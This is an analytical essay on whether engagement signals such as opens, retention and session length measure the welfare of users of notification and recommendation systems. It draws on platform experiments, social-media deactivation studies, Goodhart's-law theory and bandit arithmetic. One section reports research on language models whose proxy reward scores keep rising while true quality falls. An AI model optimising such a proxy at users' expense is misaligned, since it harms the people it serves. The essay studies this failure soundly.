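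Pinterest also introduced a penalty for recommendations that users open and quickly abandon. The first version applied to any view under one second that led to no further valuable action, and overall results on the home feed improved. A longer measurement then showed that engagement and retention were getting worse among less regular users, for whom views of between half a second and a second often signalled interest. The average gain had masked a change of sign in one group, which sign preservation rules out. Pinterest lowered the limit to half a second for less regular users and adjusted the penalty's weight. In a month-long test, the trends in active users were positive for both groups, and people hid or reported fewer Pins.

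Pinterest has since added the deeper-session reward to the model that ranks its notifications. Compared with a model that predicted only immediate engagement, this raised the number of successful sessions by 0.14% and weekly active users by about 0.11%. A session counts as successful if it includes at least one listed action, such as saving, searching or opening a Pin. Wang and colleagues justify this measure by its correlation with weekly activity, but they don't say whether the correlation holds across experiments or only across users. In Thumbtack's artificial test, the proxy that led to the worst message also correlated strongly across users.

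## Whether engagement shows that users are better off

Even if an operator's reward were a perfect proxy for retention, ranking messages exactly by how many people would still be using the app in three months, it would not show that those people were better off for staying. There is a serious argument that most of them would be.

### The case for trusting what people do

Economists often infer what people want from what they choose, a method known as *revealed preference*. Marta has opened her course on 40 evenings when she could have read a novel or gone to bed. In choosing, she took into account how tired she was, what else she had to do and how much the move to Lisbon worries her, almost none of which the operator knows.

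Retention is stronger evidence than taps that users are better off. Users can't tell whether a notification is worth opening until they have opened it, so a misleading one can win a tap. By the second month they know what the messages are usually like. If the messages waste their time, they can mute them or delete the app, and a learner rewarded for long-term retention then receives less reward. The alternatives to engagement metrics also have faults. Users can say in a survey that they want fewer distractions without giving anything up, whereas leaving an app means losing whatever it offers. An operator that overrules its users for their own good needs some reason to think that it knows better than they do.

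People also behave as if these services were worth money to them. In *Consumer Demand and Market Competition with Time-Intensive Goods*, Goodman, Henry de Frahan and colleagues (2026) offered randomly chosen users payments to spend less time on Facebook or Instagram. From the responses they estimated *consumer surplus*, which here means the value people get from a service minus the nuisance of its advertising. It came to about $3.40 per user per day for Facebook and $2.10 for Instagram, after subtracting $0.70 and $0.20 for the advertising. The Facebook figure, about $1,240 a year, is close to earlier estimates. Several of the economists work for a consultancy, and all of them worked on Meta's behalf in an antitrust case, though Meta did not pay for the paper.

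*Productive, Anxious, Lonely* summarises similar evidence from a 2010 study in which Iqbal and Horvitz asked 20 office workers to switch off their email notifications for a week. Some found it easier to concentrate, but afterwards they all went back to notifications, which they valued for keeping them aware of incoming mail. They had tried both arrangements, so they probably knew what they were choosing.

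Even if people always choose wisely, retention shows only that they prefer the product as a whole to nothing. Suppose the value of a course's lessons is spread evenly across users from 0 to 20 points, and irritating streak warnings reduce that value by 3 points for every user. The 15% of users who value the lessons at less than 3 points will leave. The other 85% will stay and lose 3 points each, which retention figures don't show. Retention will still rise if the warnings bring back enough forgetful users who would otherwise have stopped.

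### A user of two minds

Revealed preference also assumes that people choose what they want. Kleinberg and colleagues drop this assumption by dividing a person into an impulsive self and a forward-looking self, and they treat the second self's preferences as the person's own. In their model, the platform's only goal is to make its users happy, but it can observe only their behaviour, so any harm it does comes from misjudging their preferences.

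The user works through a stream of items, which in Marta's course might be short exercises. While she is still interested, each exercise is worth v̄ on average to her forward-looking self, and she could spend the same time on something else worth W to her. After each exercise, she still wants more with probability q, which determines the content's *span*. With probability p, the exercise also appeals to her impulsive self, and she starts the next one without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call p *moreishness*, after food like crisps that makes people want one more bite.

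A session then has two phases. In the first, Marta wants to be there. It lasts 1/(1 − q) exercises on average, and each brings her a net gain of v̄ − W. In the second, she has had enough but keeps going on impulse, for p/(1 − p) exercises on average, and each costs her W. The expected session length T and net utility S are therefore

E[T] = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

E[S] = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

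If the second expression is negative, her forward-looking self doesn't open the app at all, and both quantities are zero.

The table applies these formulas to invented versions of the course, with W set to 1.

| Version of the course | p | q | v̄ | Exercises per session | Net utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.8 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| More worth learning | 0 | 0.9 | 3 | 10 | 20 |
| Harder to put down | 5/6 | 0.8 | 3 | 10 | 5 |
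| Padded out | 0 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 10 | 5 |
| Better exercises | 0 | 0.8 | 4 | 5 | 15 |

Three of the changes double the length of the session. One of them doubles Marta's utility and the other two halve it, but an operator that measures only session length can't tell them apart. The course might become harder to put down because it starts the next exercise automatically. The padded version spreads one explanation over several exercises, so she needs more of them to learn the same thing. In the last row, better exercises make her 50% better off, but session length doesn't change.

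Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the most engaging content can fail to be the best for the user only through moreishness or padding. Suppose that the most engaging content is not the best, and is no more moreish than the best content. Its impulsive phase then lasts no longer, so the extra session length must come from a larger q. If each item were also worth at least as much, the user would be at least as well off as with the best content. This contradicts the supposition, so each item must be worth less.

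The result can also be turned around to give conditions under which engagement is a safe target. If p never exceeds α, and the average value per item is always within β of some v₀, choosing the most engaging content costs the user at most

2β · E[T\*] + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α),

where T\* is the session length with the content that is best for her. With α = 0.05, β = 0.1, v₀ = 3 and ten exercises per session, this is about 2.2 points out of roughly 20. An operator can't check the conditions from session lengths, however, because it observes neither p nor v̄.

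People often enjoy the things they find hard to put down, so moreishness isn't always bad. Suppose making the original course more moreish also makes it more valuable, so that v̄ = 3 + p. As p rises from zero to about 0.55, sessions get longer and Marta's utility goes up from 10 to 11.5. Beyond that point, sessions keep getting longer while her utility falls. At a p of about 0.94, she does nearly 20 exercises at a time and gains nothing from them. If p rises any further, she stops using the course. An operator that compared engagement with welfare early on would find them rising together, and would later see no sign in the engagement data that she was about to leave.

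### What the freedom to leave guarantees

Defenders of retention are right that, in this model, nobody keeps using an app that makes them worse off than having no app, because the forward-looking self decides whether to open it. But retention doesn't show that the app makes them better off. In the example, the most engaging version of the course leaves Marta exactly as well off as she would be without it, because the operator has converted all the benefit she could have had into longer sessions.

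Notifications can undermine even this guarantee. Kleinberg and colleagues discuss how videos that friends share on other platforms can draw people into a service before their forward-looking self can refuse. A push notification can do the same. In the original course with p at 0.95, Marta would gain 10 points in the first phase of a session and lose 19 in the second, so she would never choose to open the app. If she taps a notification by reflex, she does 24 exercises on average and ends up 9 points worse off. A visit that a user starts herself is therefore better evidence of value than one that follows a notification, but the rewards in messaging systems consist largely of visits that follow notifications.

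Marta could prevent this by muting the app, if she foresees the problem and gets round to it. Kleinberg and colleagues cite *Digital Addiction* (2022), by the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, as evidence of self-control problems with social media, and add that habit formation may play a major role in overuse. They leave habit out of their own model, assuming that users do not change over time and can accurately predict how much they will get out of a visit. If months of streak warnings have made the evening visit automatic, the decision to open the app may also be impulsive.

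Which self better judges Marta's welfare is also open to dispute. Her forward-looking self may have drawn up a joyless study plan, and the self that does an easy lesson to unwind after work may have a better idea of what she needs. The model excludes this possibility because it defines welfare as considered preference. Its results show what happens if that standard is right, but they don't support the standard itself.

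An operator can still look in its ordinary data for signs that engagement isn't making users better off. If fewer people visit but those who remain have longer sessions, the content is probably moreish. Asking people after a session how satisfied they were can also help, because when p is greater than q, expected utility falls with session length once sessions are long enough, as most of the extra time is impulsive. A third sign is more users adding break reminders to their own feeds while the platform is optimising for engagement.

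### Tweets that people engage with and tweets they want

The model shows that engagement and preference can diverge, but not how far they diverge in practice. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared the two on Twitter in February 2023. For each of 806 participants, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown, ranked by predicted engagement, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

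Internal tests at Twitter had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform, so it was increasing engagement as intended. Yet people liked its choices only slightly better than the chronological selection overall, by 0.06 standard deviations (SD), and for political tweets they preferred the chronological selection by 0.18 SD.

Milli and colleagues found that political tweets chosen by the algorithm expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed (by 0.75 SD) and made readers angrier (by 0.37 SD). Across all tweets, the algorithm's choices made readers feel more anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness, the four emotions the study asked about. A reward based on responses may favour tweets that provoke strong feelings, whether or not people welcome those feelings.

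The participants came from an online crowd-working site, and were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. They also judged tweets one by one in a survey rather than scrolling as they normally would. Stated preferences are also not necessarily considered ones. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the tweets by what people said they wanted, the feed became less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards that side stayed about the same. On reflection, some users might not endorse that feed either.

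### Five more weeks without Facebook or Instagram

The best evidence on reported well-being comes from an experiment before the 2020 US presidential election. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered a random 27% of participants $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the election. The others got $25 to stay off for only the first of those weeks, so the experiment measures the effect of five extra weeks. At the end, participants reported how much of the time over the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious, and the researchers combined the three answers into an index.

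The index improved by 0.060 SD for people who left Facebook and by 0.041 SD for people who left Instagram. The Facebook result is statistically significant (p < 0.01), even after adjusting for the study's many other outcomes. The Instagram result is significant only before that adjustment (p = 0.016 before, p = 0.14 after). Exploratory analyses suggest that the Facebook effect came mainly from people over 35 and the Instagram effect from women under 25, but a new experiment would need to confirm this.

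These effects are small. An improvement of 0.060 SD would move a person from the middle of the distribution to roughly the 52nd percentile, and is less than a quarter of the average effect of psychological interventions in one meta-analysis. But the participants were regular users, and on average they felt slightly better without the service, whereas revealed preference would suggest that they should feel worse.

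The comparison is mostly between using Facebook or Instagram and using other apps. Data from participants' phones showed that most of the time freed by leaving Facebook, and all of the time freed by leaving Instagram, went to other apps. Goodman and colleagues found a larger shift to offline activities when they paid people to cut down, with 39% of the time diverted from Facebook and 29% of that from Instagram spent offline. If people replace one app with another, leaving the first may have little effect on their mood, even if they would feel much better with less screen time overall.

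The payment people accept to give up the platform suggests that they benefit from it, but their reported mood suggests otherwise. Everyone in the election experiment had agreed to give it up for $25 a week, or about $3.60 a day, which is close to the average daily value that Goodman and colleagues estimated for Facebook. People may value things that questions about mood don't capture, such as news from relatives or invitations to events. Alternatively, the payment may partly measure compulsion. If Marta keeps scrolling on impulse however much somebody offers her to stop, an economist who assumes that she is choosing freely will conclude that she values scrolling highly.

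Allcott and colleagues also compared their experimental results with those from the usual non-experimental methods of relating social media use to emotional state. The non-experimental estimates were biased in unpredictable directions. An operator that surveys its users and finds heavy users happier or less happy than light users therefore learns little about how the app affects them.

The project was a partnership with Meta, but independent academics had the final say over the analysis. The study covers only people who were willing to leave for the money, and their friends stayed. It also took place before a stressful election, though the effects did not differ significantly for more politically engaged people.

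### Trials of notifications themselves

Deactivating Facebook removes the feed, contact with friends and notifications together, so studies of deactivation can't show the effect of notifications alone. Trials that change only notifications are much smaller.

In *Productive, Anxious, Lonely*, 30 volunteers aged 19 to 56 spent one working day with notifications switched off on all their devices and another with their usual settings. Half began with the notification-free day. The researchers had planned a week for each condition, but too many people refused to go without notifications for that long. At the end of each day, participants rated statements from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). The table shows the average ratings for some of these statements.

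| Feeling | Without alerts | Usual settings | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distracted | 1.9 | 2.6 | yes |
| Productive | 3.9 | 3.4 | yes |
| As responsive as usual | 3.0 | 4.0 | yes |
| Worried about missing notifications | 2.9 | 1.8 | yes |
| Connected with one's social group | 3.1 | 3.9 | yes |
| Stressed | 2.0 | 2.0 | no |
| Relaxed | 3.5 | 3.3 | no |
| Lonely | 1.7 | 1.4 | no |

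People got more done without alerts, but they felt cut off and checked their phones more often for anything they might have missed. The paper's title refers to loneliness, but the difference in loneliness fell just short of significance (p = 0.06). The study tested 13 statements with 30 people, so some of the weaker results may be due to chance, and one day is too short for anyone to get used to the change. The same paper describes a longer trial by Kushlev and colleagues, in which 221 participants spent one week with alerts on and the phone within reach, and another with alerts off and the phone out of sight. They reported more inattention and hyperactivity in the week with alerts on. Because the trial changed both the alerts and where the phone was kept, the alerts may not explain the whole difference.

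Notifications can be delivered in batches instead of as they arrive. For *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being*, Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues (2019) recruited smartphone owners in India through an online labour market and analysed data from 237 of them. After a week with normal notifications, an app on their phones randomly assigned them to one of four schedules for two weeks: notifications as usual, a batch every hour, a batch at 9 AM, 3 PM and 9 PM, or no notifications. Participants could still open any app to look for messages. Each evening they answered questions about their day.

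People who got notifications in three batches a day felt more attentive, in a better mood, less stressed and more in control of their phones than people on the usual schedule. The paper's abstract lists both higher and lower productivity among the results, but the researchers' later summary, *Batching Notifications Can Improve Attention, Well-Being, and Productivity*, reports only that people felt more productive. The group with no notifications got few of these benefits and reported more anxiety and more fear of missing out.

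The trial was large enough to detect medium-sized effects but not small ones. It also measured many feelings, which increases the chance of false positives. Fitz and colleagues left out about 31% of those who started the study because they completed too few surveys. Dropouts were equally common in the treatment and control groups, so excluding them probably didn't create the differences, but the results may not apply to people who found the schedule or the surveys tiresome. Only 19% of the participants were women, and the researchers had no objective measures of learning, the outcome Marta would most like to know about.

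These results matter for the argument that users can mute whatever they dislike. Like the charity donors mentioned earlier, people may put up with unwelcome messages so as not to miss others, so leaving notifications on doesn't show that their number or timing is right. In the batching trial, the schedule with the clearest benefits was one that most people can't easily choose for a single app.

*Beyond the Buzz* (2025) describes the existing evidence on the common advice to switch notifications off as limited, and tests the advice in a preregistered randomised trial with 205 participants. The trial combines logs of phone use with daily diaries of how participants felt. This design is well suited to studying engagement because people who use their phones less may feel better, worse or the same.

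These trials silenced automated messages, such as reminders from shops and language courses, along with messages from friends, so they don't show the effect of silencing automated messages alone. Messaging apps produce the largest share of notifications on most phones, and silencing a friend's message is probably more likely to make someone feel less connected than silencing a streak warning. The trials may therefore overstate the anxiety and loss of contact that would follow from silencing an automated messaging system. They may also overstate the gain in concentration, since one app accounts for only a few of the day's interruptions.

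### When a returning user still has the problem

The same ambiguity arises when the user starts the conversation. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Meta predicts whether a new version of an AI assistant will increase engagement before any users try it. The team trained a classifier to estimate, from a conversation with the assistant, the chance that the user will start a new session within six hours. The classifier scores each version's answers on the same 4,832 test cases. A formula fitted to past experiments then predicts the effect on engagement from the difference between two versions' scores and other information about the versions.

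Li and colleagues tested the formula on 113 comparisons from eight later experiments, each of which measured engagement over seven days. The formula made 75 confident predictions, of which 58 matched a statistically significant result and none contradicted one. The classifier's unadjusted score made 72 confident predictions, of which 24 were right and 31 pointed in the wrong direction. Most of the improvement came from comparisons between models of different capability, where the formula accounts for the difference. The test did not establish any improvement for comparisons between models of similar capability.

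This is fairly good evidence that a fast signal is linked to a slower measure of engagement, but it provides no evidence about welfare. Li and colleagues write, "Engagement is not user welfare." A user may return within six hours because the assistant was useful or because it wasn't, and the label is the same in both cases. The researchers warn that a system tuned to engagement can reward needlessly long interactions, and they recommend using their method only to decide which versions to test first.

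Suppose Marta asks an assistant whether her Lisbon landlord can keep her deposit. One version answers clearly, and 20% of people with questions like hers return within six hours to ask about something else. Another version gives a muddled answer, and 35% return, mostly to ask the same thing again. A system optimised for returns will select the muddled version. Over several months, users might leave for a better assistant, and optimising for retention would then correct the mistake. But many users will stay if the competing assistants are just as muddled, or if switching means losing a long history of conversations.

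An assistant's operator could at least check whether an answer resolved the user's question, but an unrequested push message often has no question to check against.

### Messages that make engagement a better or worse guide

Engagement is most informative about welfare when a user has asked for a message for a specific purpose and can respond only by doing what she meant to do. If Marta sets a reminder for a half-hour lesson on Tuesdays and Thursdays, and often finishes the lesson after getting it, the reminder is probably serving her own goal. She was planning ahead when she set it, and half an hour of work is hard to do by reflex. If she starts ignoring the reminder, that is informative too. Her responses would be less informative if a ten-second exercise counted as completing the lesson.

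Purchases fall somewhere in between. People usually think about whether they want something before paying for it, so a booking is stronger evidence than a tap that the user is better off. If Marta books a tutoring session to get a discount that expires at midnight, she has less time to think, and her booking is weaker evidence, particularly if she later cancels it.

Some messages are useful without any response. "Your lesson has moved to 6 PM" is most useful if Marta can read it on the lock screen and put the phone away. A learning algorithm rewarded for taps will favour "Your lesson time has changed", because she has to open the app to find out the new time. As with the padded course, she goes through more steps to get the same information. A fall in engagement may also be good news, if Marta has learned enough Portuguese that she no longer needs the course.

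Users' responses are the least reliable evidence of benefit when a message works through curiosity, alarm or the fear of losing something. Fitz and colleagues compare unpredictable notifications to slot machines, since people keep checking for a reward that only sometimes comes. A message such as "Someone commented on your answer" may work like this, and so may a warning that a 40-day streak is about to end. People may be glad to get either. But a version that gets more taps may just be better at provoking them, without helping users more. Twitter's users, for example, engaged with angry political tweets that they said they didn't want.

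A single system often sends all these kinds of message and scores them on the same scale. Suppose 5% of users tap the notice about the lesson time, 20% tap the streak warning, and the operator allows one push notification a day. A learning algorithm rewarded for taps will send Marta the streak warning on the day her lesson time changes, and she will turn up at the wrong time.

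## What more data corrects and what it makes worse

More data would not have got Marta to her lesson on time. Another million notifications would only have given the algorithm stronger evidence that the streak warning gets more taps than the lesson notice.

Two errors separate a learner's estimates from user welfare. *Estimation error* is the gap between a message's estimated open rate and its true open rate. *Proxy error* is the gap between the true open rate, converted to the unit of welfare, and the message's actual effect on the user's welfare. For a push notification with a true open rate of 14%, the typical estimation error is about 3.5 percentage points after 100 sends and 0.35 points after 10,000. The proxy error doesn't change, because more sends only make the estimate of the open rate more precise.

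### How much a wrong reward can cost

Let r(a) be the true proxy value of an action a and w(a) its welfare, on one scale, and suppose that the two differ by at most e for every action. Let â be the action with the highest proxy value and a\* the one that is best for the user. Then

w(â) ≥ r(â) − e ≥ r(a\*) − e ≥ w(a\*) − 2e.

The outer steps use the limit on the proxy error, and the middle step holds because no action has a higher proxy value than â. A learner that has found â therefore loses at most 2e of welfare per decision.

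A learner that is still exploring also loses something by choosing actions with lower proxy values than â. Adding up both losses over T decisions gives

welfare regret(T) ≤ proxy regret(T) + 2eT.

Under Thompson sampling, the average proxy regret per decision shrinks towards zero, but the term 2eT grows in proportion to the number of decisions, T. This term is only an upper limit, and the true loss is zero if â is also the best action for the user. But if â is worse for the user by a fixed amount, the learner loses that amount at every decision once it has settled on â, so its welfare regret grows in proportion to T.

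The same arithmetic appears in bandit problems where the learner's model of the reward has the wrong shape, such as a straight line fitted to a curve. If the model can be wrong by up to ε anywhere, a regret term proportional to εT is unavoidable, according to *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025). The paper studies a milder condition, under which the error may be large for poor actions but must shrink for actions close to the best. Similarly, a proxy for welfare can badly misjudge a push at 3 AM and still lead the learner to the best message, if it values the best message correctly and overrates every other message by less than the welfare gap between that message and the best one.

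### A learner that improves while users do worse

In the earlier example, the morning email had an open rate of 10% and the evening push had an open rate of 14%. Suppose that, by the standard of considered preference, each email is worth +0.02 to the user compared with no message, and each push is worth −0.01 because it interrupts the evening. The table shows the share of pushes that Thompson sampling reached after 0, 100, 300 and 1,000 sends of each message. The last column swaps the two welfare values.

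| Share of pushes | Opens per 100 messages | Welfare per message | Welfare with values swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.0 | +0.005 | +0.005 |
| 80% | 13.2 | −0.004 | +0.014 |
| 93% | 13.7 | −0.0079 | +0.0179 |
| 99.7% | 14.0 | −0.0099 | +0.0199 |

With the original values, users benefit slightly while the learner has no data and picks messages at random. Once two thirds of the messages are pushes, the average benefit is zero, and beyond that point users would be better off with no messages. The learner works as designed throughout, and opens increase at every step.

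Suppose 2,000 of the first million messages are emails. The learner's proxy regret is 80 opens, and its welfare regret is 29,940 units, because the 998,000 pushes each leave the user 0.03 units worse off than an email would. If only 100 of the next million are emails, proxy regret rises by 4 opens and welfare regret by almost 30,000 units.

The 2e bound holds here but would not have helped the operator. If an open counts as 0.1 units of welfare, the proxy values are 0.010 for the email and 0.014 for the push. Subtracting the same amount from both doesn't affect the learner's choice, and subtracting 0.007 makes the largest error as small as possible. The proxy is then 0.017 too low for the email and 0.017 too high for the push, so the bound is 0.034, which is more than the 0.03 difference in welfare between the two messages. A limit on the proxy error is useful only if it is small compared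 with the differences between messages, and a single notification usually has little effect on welfare.

In the last column, the push is a reminder users are glad to get, and the email reaches them as they leave for work. The learner receives the same opens and makes the same choices, but average welfare roughly quadruples. The operator couldn't use its log of opens to tell the two cases apart.

Real users will differ in which message is better for them. If the push is better for 70% of them and the email for the other 30%, and the learner has no feature that distinguishes the two groups, average welfare rises from +0.005 to about +0.011 as it learns. The 30% go from a small benefit to a loss of 0.0099 per message. More data can therefore raise average welfare while leaving a large minority worse off than if they received no messages.

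### Picking the winner from a large library

When a proxy is used to choose from a large library of messages, the winner usually ranks first partly because it is good and partly because the proxy overestimates its value.

Suppose the welfare effects of the messages follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The proxy score is welfare plus an independent normal error with the same standard deviation. The learner has the exact proxy score for every message and sends the one with the highest score.

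| Messages in the library | Expected score of the winner | Expected welfare of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

Exactly half of the winner's expected score is welfare. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula, which for means of zero is

E[welfare | score] = score × Var(welfare) / (Var(welfare) + Var(error)).

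If the error had three times the variance of welfare, welfare would account for a quarter of the score's variance. The highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates would have an expected score of 6.48 and an expected welfare of 1.62.

The overestimate grows from 1.09 to 2.29 with the larger library, so an operator that took the scores at face value would be more disappointed. Users would still be better off because welfare also grows, so selection on error is not in itself a reason to stop optimising. Estimation error also adds to the overestimate when a learner compares 1,000 messages after a few sends of each, but more sends remove that part.

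The error need not be independent of welfare. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, let the two vary together. With a for the variance of the goal, b for that of the error and c for their covariance, the goal's share of a high score is

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

If the goal varies more than the error, this share is always positive, and choosing by the proxy keeps raising the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case "benign", although the correlation between proxy and goal goes to zero among the highest-scoring options. In the example with equal variances, the correlation is 0.71 across all messages but only about 0.30 among the top 1%. An operator that checked the proxy on its best messages might wrongly conclude that the proxy was never useful.

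The share can be negative if errors vary more than welfare and mostly raise the scores of harmful messages. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the share is −0.25, so a higher score means lower expected welfare from the start, as in the surrogate paradox.

### When more selection lowers welfare

Welfare can also rise and then fall as the library grows. Suppose the proxy is perfect except that one message in 1,000 is misleading, which adds 10 points to its score. The expected welfare of the winner is 1.52 in a library of 10 messages and 2.27 in a library of 100, but only 1.37 in a library of 1,000. The small libraries rarely contain a misleading message. The library of 1,000 usually contains at least one, and a misleading message then wins regardless of its effect on users.

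El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analyse this problem for errors with a *heavy tail*, meaning that very large errors are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution. In one of their cases, the goal lies anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal probability and the error follows a power law. As selection gets stricter, the expected goal rises, then drops sharply to what a random choice would give, because an extreme score is then far more likely to come from an extreme error than from an unusually good option. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a similar result for errors that are independent of the goal and have a sufficiently heavier tail than it does. They also show that the goal can rise without limit if the errors are independent and their tail is thin enough.

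A high correlation between measure and goal gives little protection against heavy-tailed errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that with a correlation of 0.9, selecting more strictly than the top half of the options can be counterproductive. With 0.99 the limit is the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. These figures are rules of thumb for power-law errors, and normal errors impose no such limit.

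Nobody appears to have measured the tail of the proxy error in a messaging system. A user either opens a message or doesn't, so the proxy can't take extreme values, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the failure they describe. But the harm a message does has no such bound. A push notification that displays a medical appointment on the lock screen in front of colleagues gets at most one open and may harm the user far more than any open could benefit them. El-Mhamdi and Hoang discuss this possibility but call their discussion speculative, because the error and the goal would then depend on each other.

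El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated 100,000 recommendation algorithms for a user whose tastes drift towards what she has already seen. The measure underestimated this drift. Across the algorithms, its correlation with the goal was 0.8, but the algorithm that scored highest on the measure scored 986 on the goal, compared with 56,539 for the algorithm that did best on the goal. They don't claim that this toy model proves anything about real platforms.

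Welfare can fall even without extreme errors. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) consider an optimiser with limited resources and a reward that omits some of the things people care about. Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The reward counts only the first two attributes.

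Suppose the system starts with revenue and quality at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, a total of 16. Moving resources to revenue and quality, the rewarded attributes, helps at first, and the total reaches 20 when all four are at 5. The reward has then risen from 2 to 10, but it can rise further, to a peak of 14.1 when revenue and quality are both at 7.07 and the other two are at zero. At that point the total has fallen to 14.1, lower than at the start.

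Marta's evenings are similar. The first reminders may take time from idle scrolling, but later ones may take it from her daughter or from sleep, and the reward includes neither. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a fall in welfare is inevitable, whatever the algorithm, if pushing any attribute far enough makes the world infeasible or undesirable and at least one neglected attribute can drop low enough. A messaging system may not meet the second condition, because an app that can send only one short notification a day can take only a limited part of someone's evening. This is a good argument for a cap that the learner can't change.

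Adding more events to the reward doesn't guarantee safety either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends the model to rewards that include every attribute people care about, and finds conditions under which optimising those rewards can still be catastrophic. An operator could count lessons, unsubscribes and late-night use and still get the trade-offs between them wrong.

### What researchers measured in language models

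The best measurements of this rise and fall come from language models. Developers often train a *reward model* to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, then adjust the language model to produce answers with high predicted scores. Testing many versions on people is expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They had it label pairs of answers, trained smaller proxy models on those labels, optimised against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model.

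The gold score rose and then fell as the proxy score kept rising. When the system generated n answers and kept the one with the highest proxy score, the gold score followed the formula

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where d measures how far the choice of answers has moved from the original model's, and α and β depend on the proxy. (Technically, d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence.) The curve peaks at d = α/2β. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000 and then tested it successfully with n up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the formula had log d in place of the second d. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that this second curve also fitted methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

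Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Beyond that, more comparisons raised gold scores and reduced overoptimisation, but Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of data.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their theoretical model, no policy can gain more than

σ√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

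where M is the number of comparisons, K the permitted divergence from the original model, σ the spread of gold scores, and p the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The scarcer of the two resources, data or optimisation, limits the gain. Optimising harder than the data can support brings no further benefit and risks doing harm.

They tested the role of data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, each trained on a number of comparisons, M, between 600 and 300,000. For each proxy, they tried different amounts of optimisation and recorded the highest gold score. For the smallest proxy, a linear fit to √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 57.1% for a linear fit to M. A fit to log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, though tests on the larger proxies favoured the square root. The pattern persisted when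 they added random noise that reversed about a third of the labels.

These returns diminish quickly. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), 500 times as much data would raise it by only about 40%.

### What carries over to messaging

In both experiments, the added data were labels from the gold model, which defined what counted as good. In a messaging system, the added data are records of opens. The equivalent of a gold label would be a measurement of welfare, such as a user's considered judgement of which of two messages she would rather have received. The finding that more comparisons reduce overoptimisation is therefore no reason to think that recording more opens will reduce it.

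Aouad and colleagues could also see where each gold score peaked, but an operator without a measure of welfare has no gold scores. Proxy scores alone wouldn't reveal the peak, because they keep rising after it. Even the gold model is only a stand-in, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't capture cases where people's labels differ from what they want.

One cause of the decline was that the proxy models in Gao's experiments stayed fixed while the language model moved towards answers unlike those in their training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in that data, a proxy might keep rewarding length after the answers had become far too long. This problem is probably weaker in a simple bandit, which gets a real response to every message it sends and so soon corrects its estimate for a message that only looked promising. Systems that rank messages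 with a click model trained on old logs are more exposed to this error.

A language model can also choose from an almost unlimited range of answers, whereas a bandit with only five messages can't do much harm by searching for extremes. Going from a random choice among five messages to always sending the same one is a divergence of ln 5, or 1.6. With the 2,880 combinations of timing, channel and wording in the earlier example, it would be 8.0, not far from the 10 that Gao and colleagues reached with 60,000 answers. These figures suggest that a catalogue built from components offers much more room for selection than its short lists of options imply, but they don't show where a messaging system's welfare would peak, because Gao and colleagues warn against using divergence to compare different methods. A system that lets a language model write each notification has even more room for selection.

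### How confidence removes the comparison

An operator could discover that the push notification hurts retention by comparing people who received it with similar people who received emails. But as the learning algorithm converges on the push notification, it stops sending the emails required for this comparison.

Suppose a course with a million users assigns each of them one channel for a month. Of those who get emails, 61% are still using the course afterwards, compared with 60% of those who get push notifications. If the learning algorithm sends emails to one user in 330, about 3,000 people get them, and the standard error of their retention rate is about 0.9 percentage points, so the true one-point difference would be hard to distinguish from chance.

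If the operator instead assigns 10% of users at random, half to each channel, it can compare two groups of 50,000. The standard error of the difference falls to about 0.3 points, so the operator would probably notice the problem. Sending the 50,000 random emails reduces opens by 2,000 per round of messages, or about 1.4% of the total. The random tenth of traffic that Thumbtack kept in its later push test served the same purpose.

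A contextual bandit makes the comparison harder still, because it sends the few remaining emails to unusual users. The operator can correct for this by giving more weight to users who got a message they were unlikely to get. But if the chance of an email was one in 330, each user who got one counts 330 times, and a few people can decide the result.

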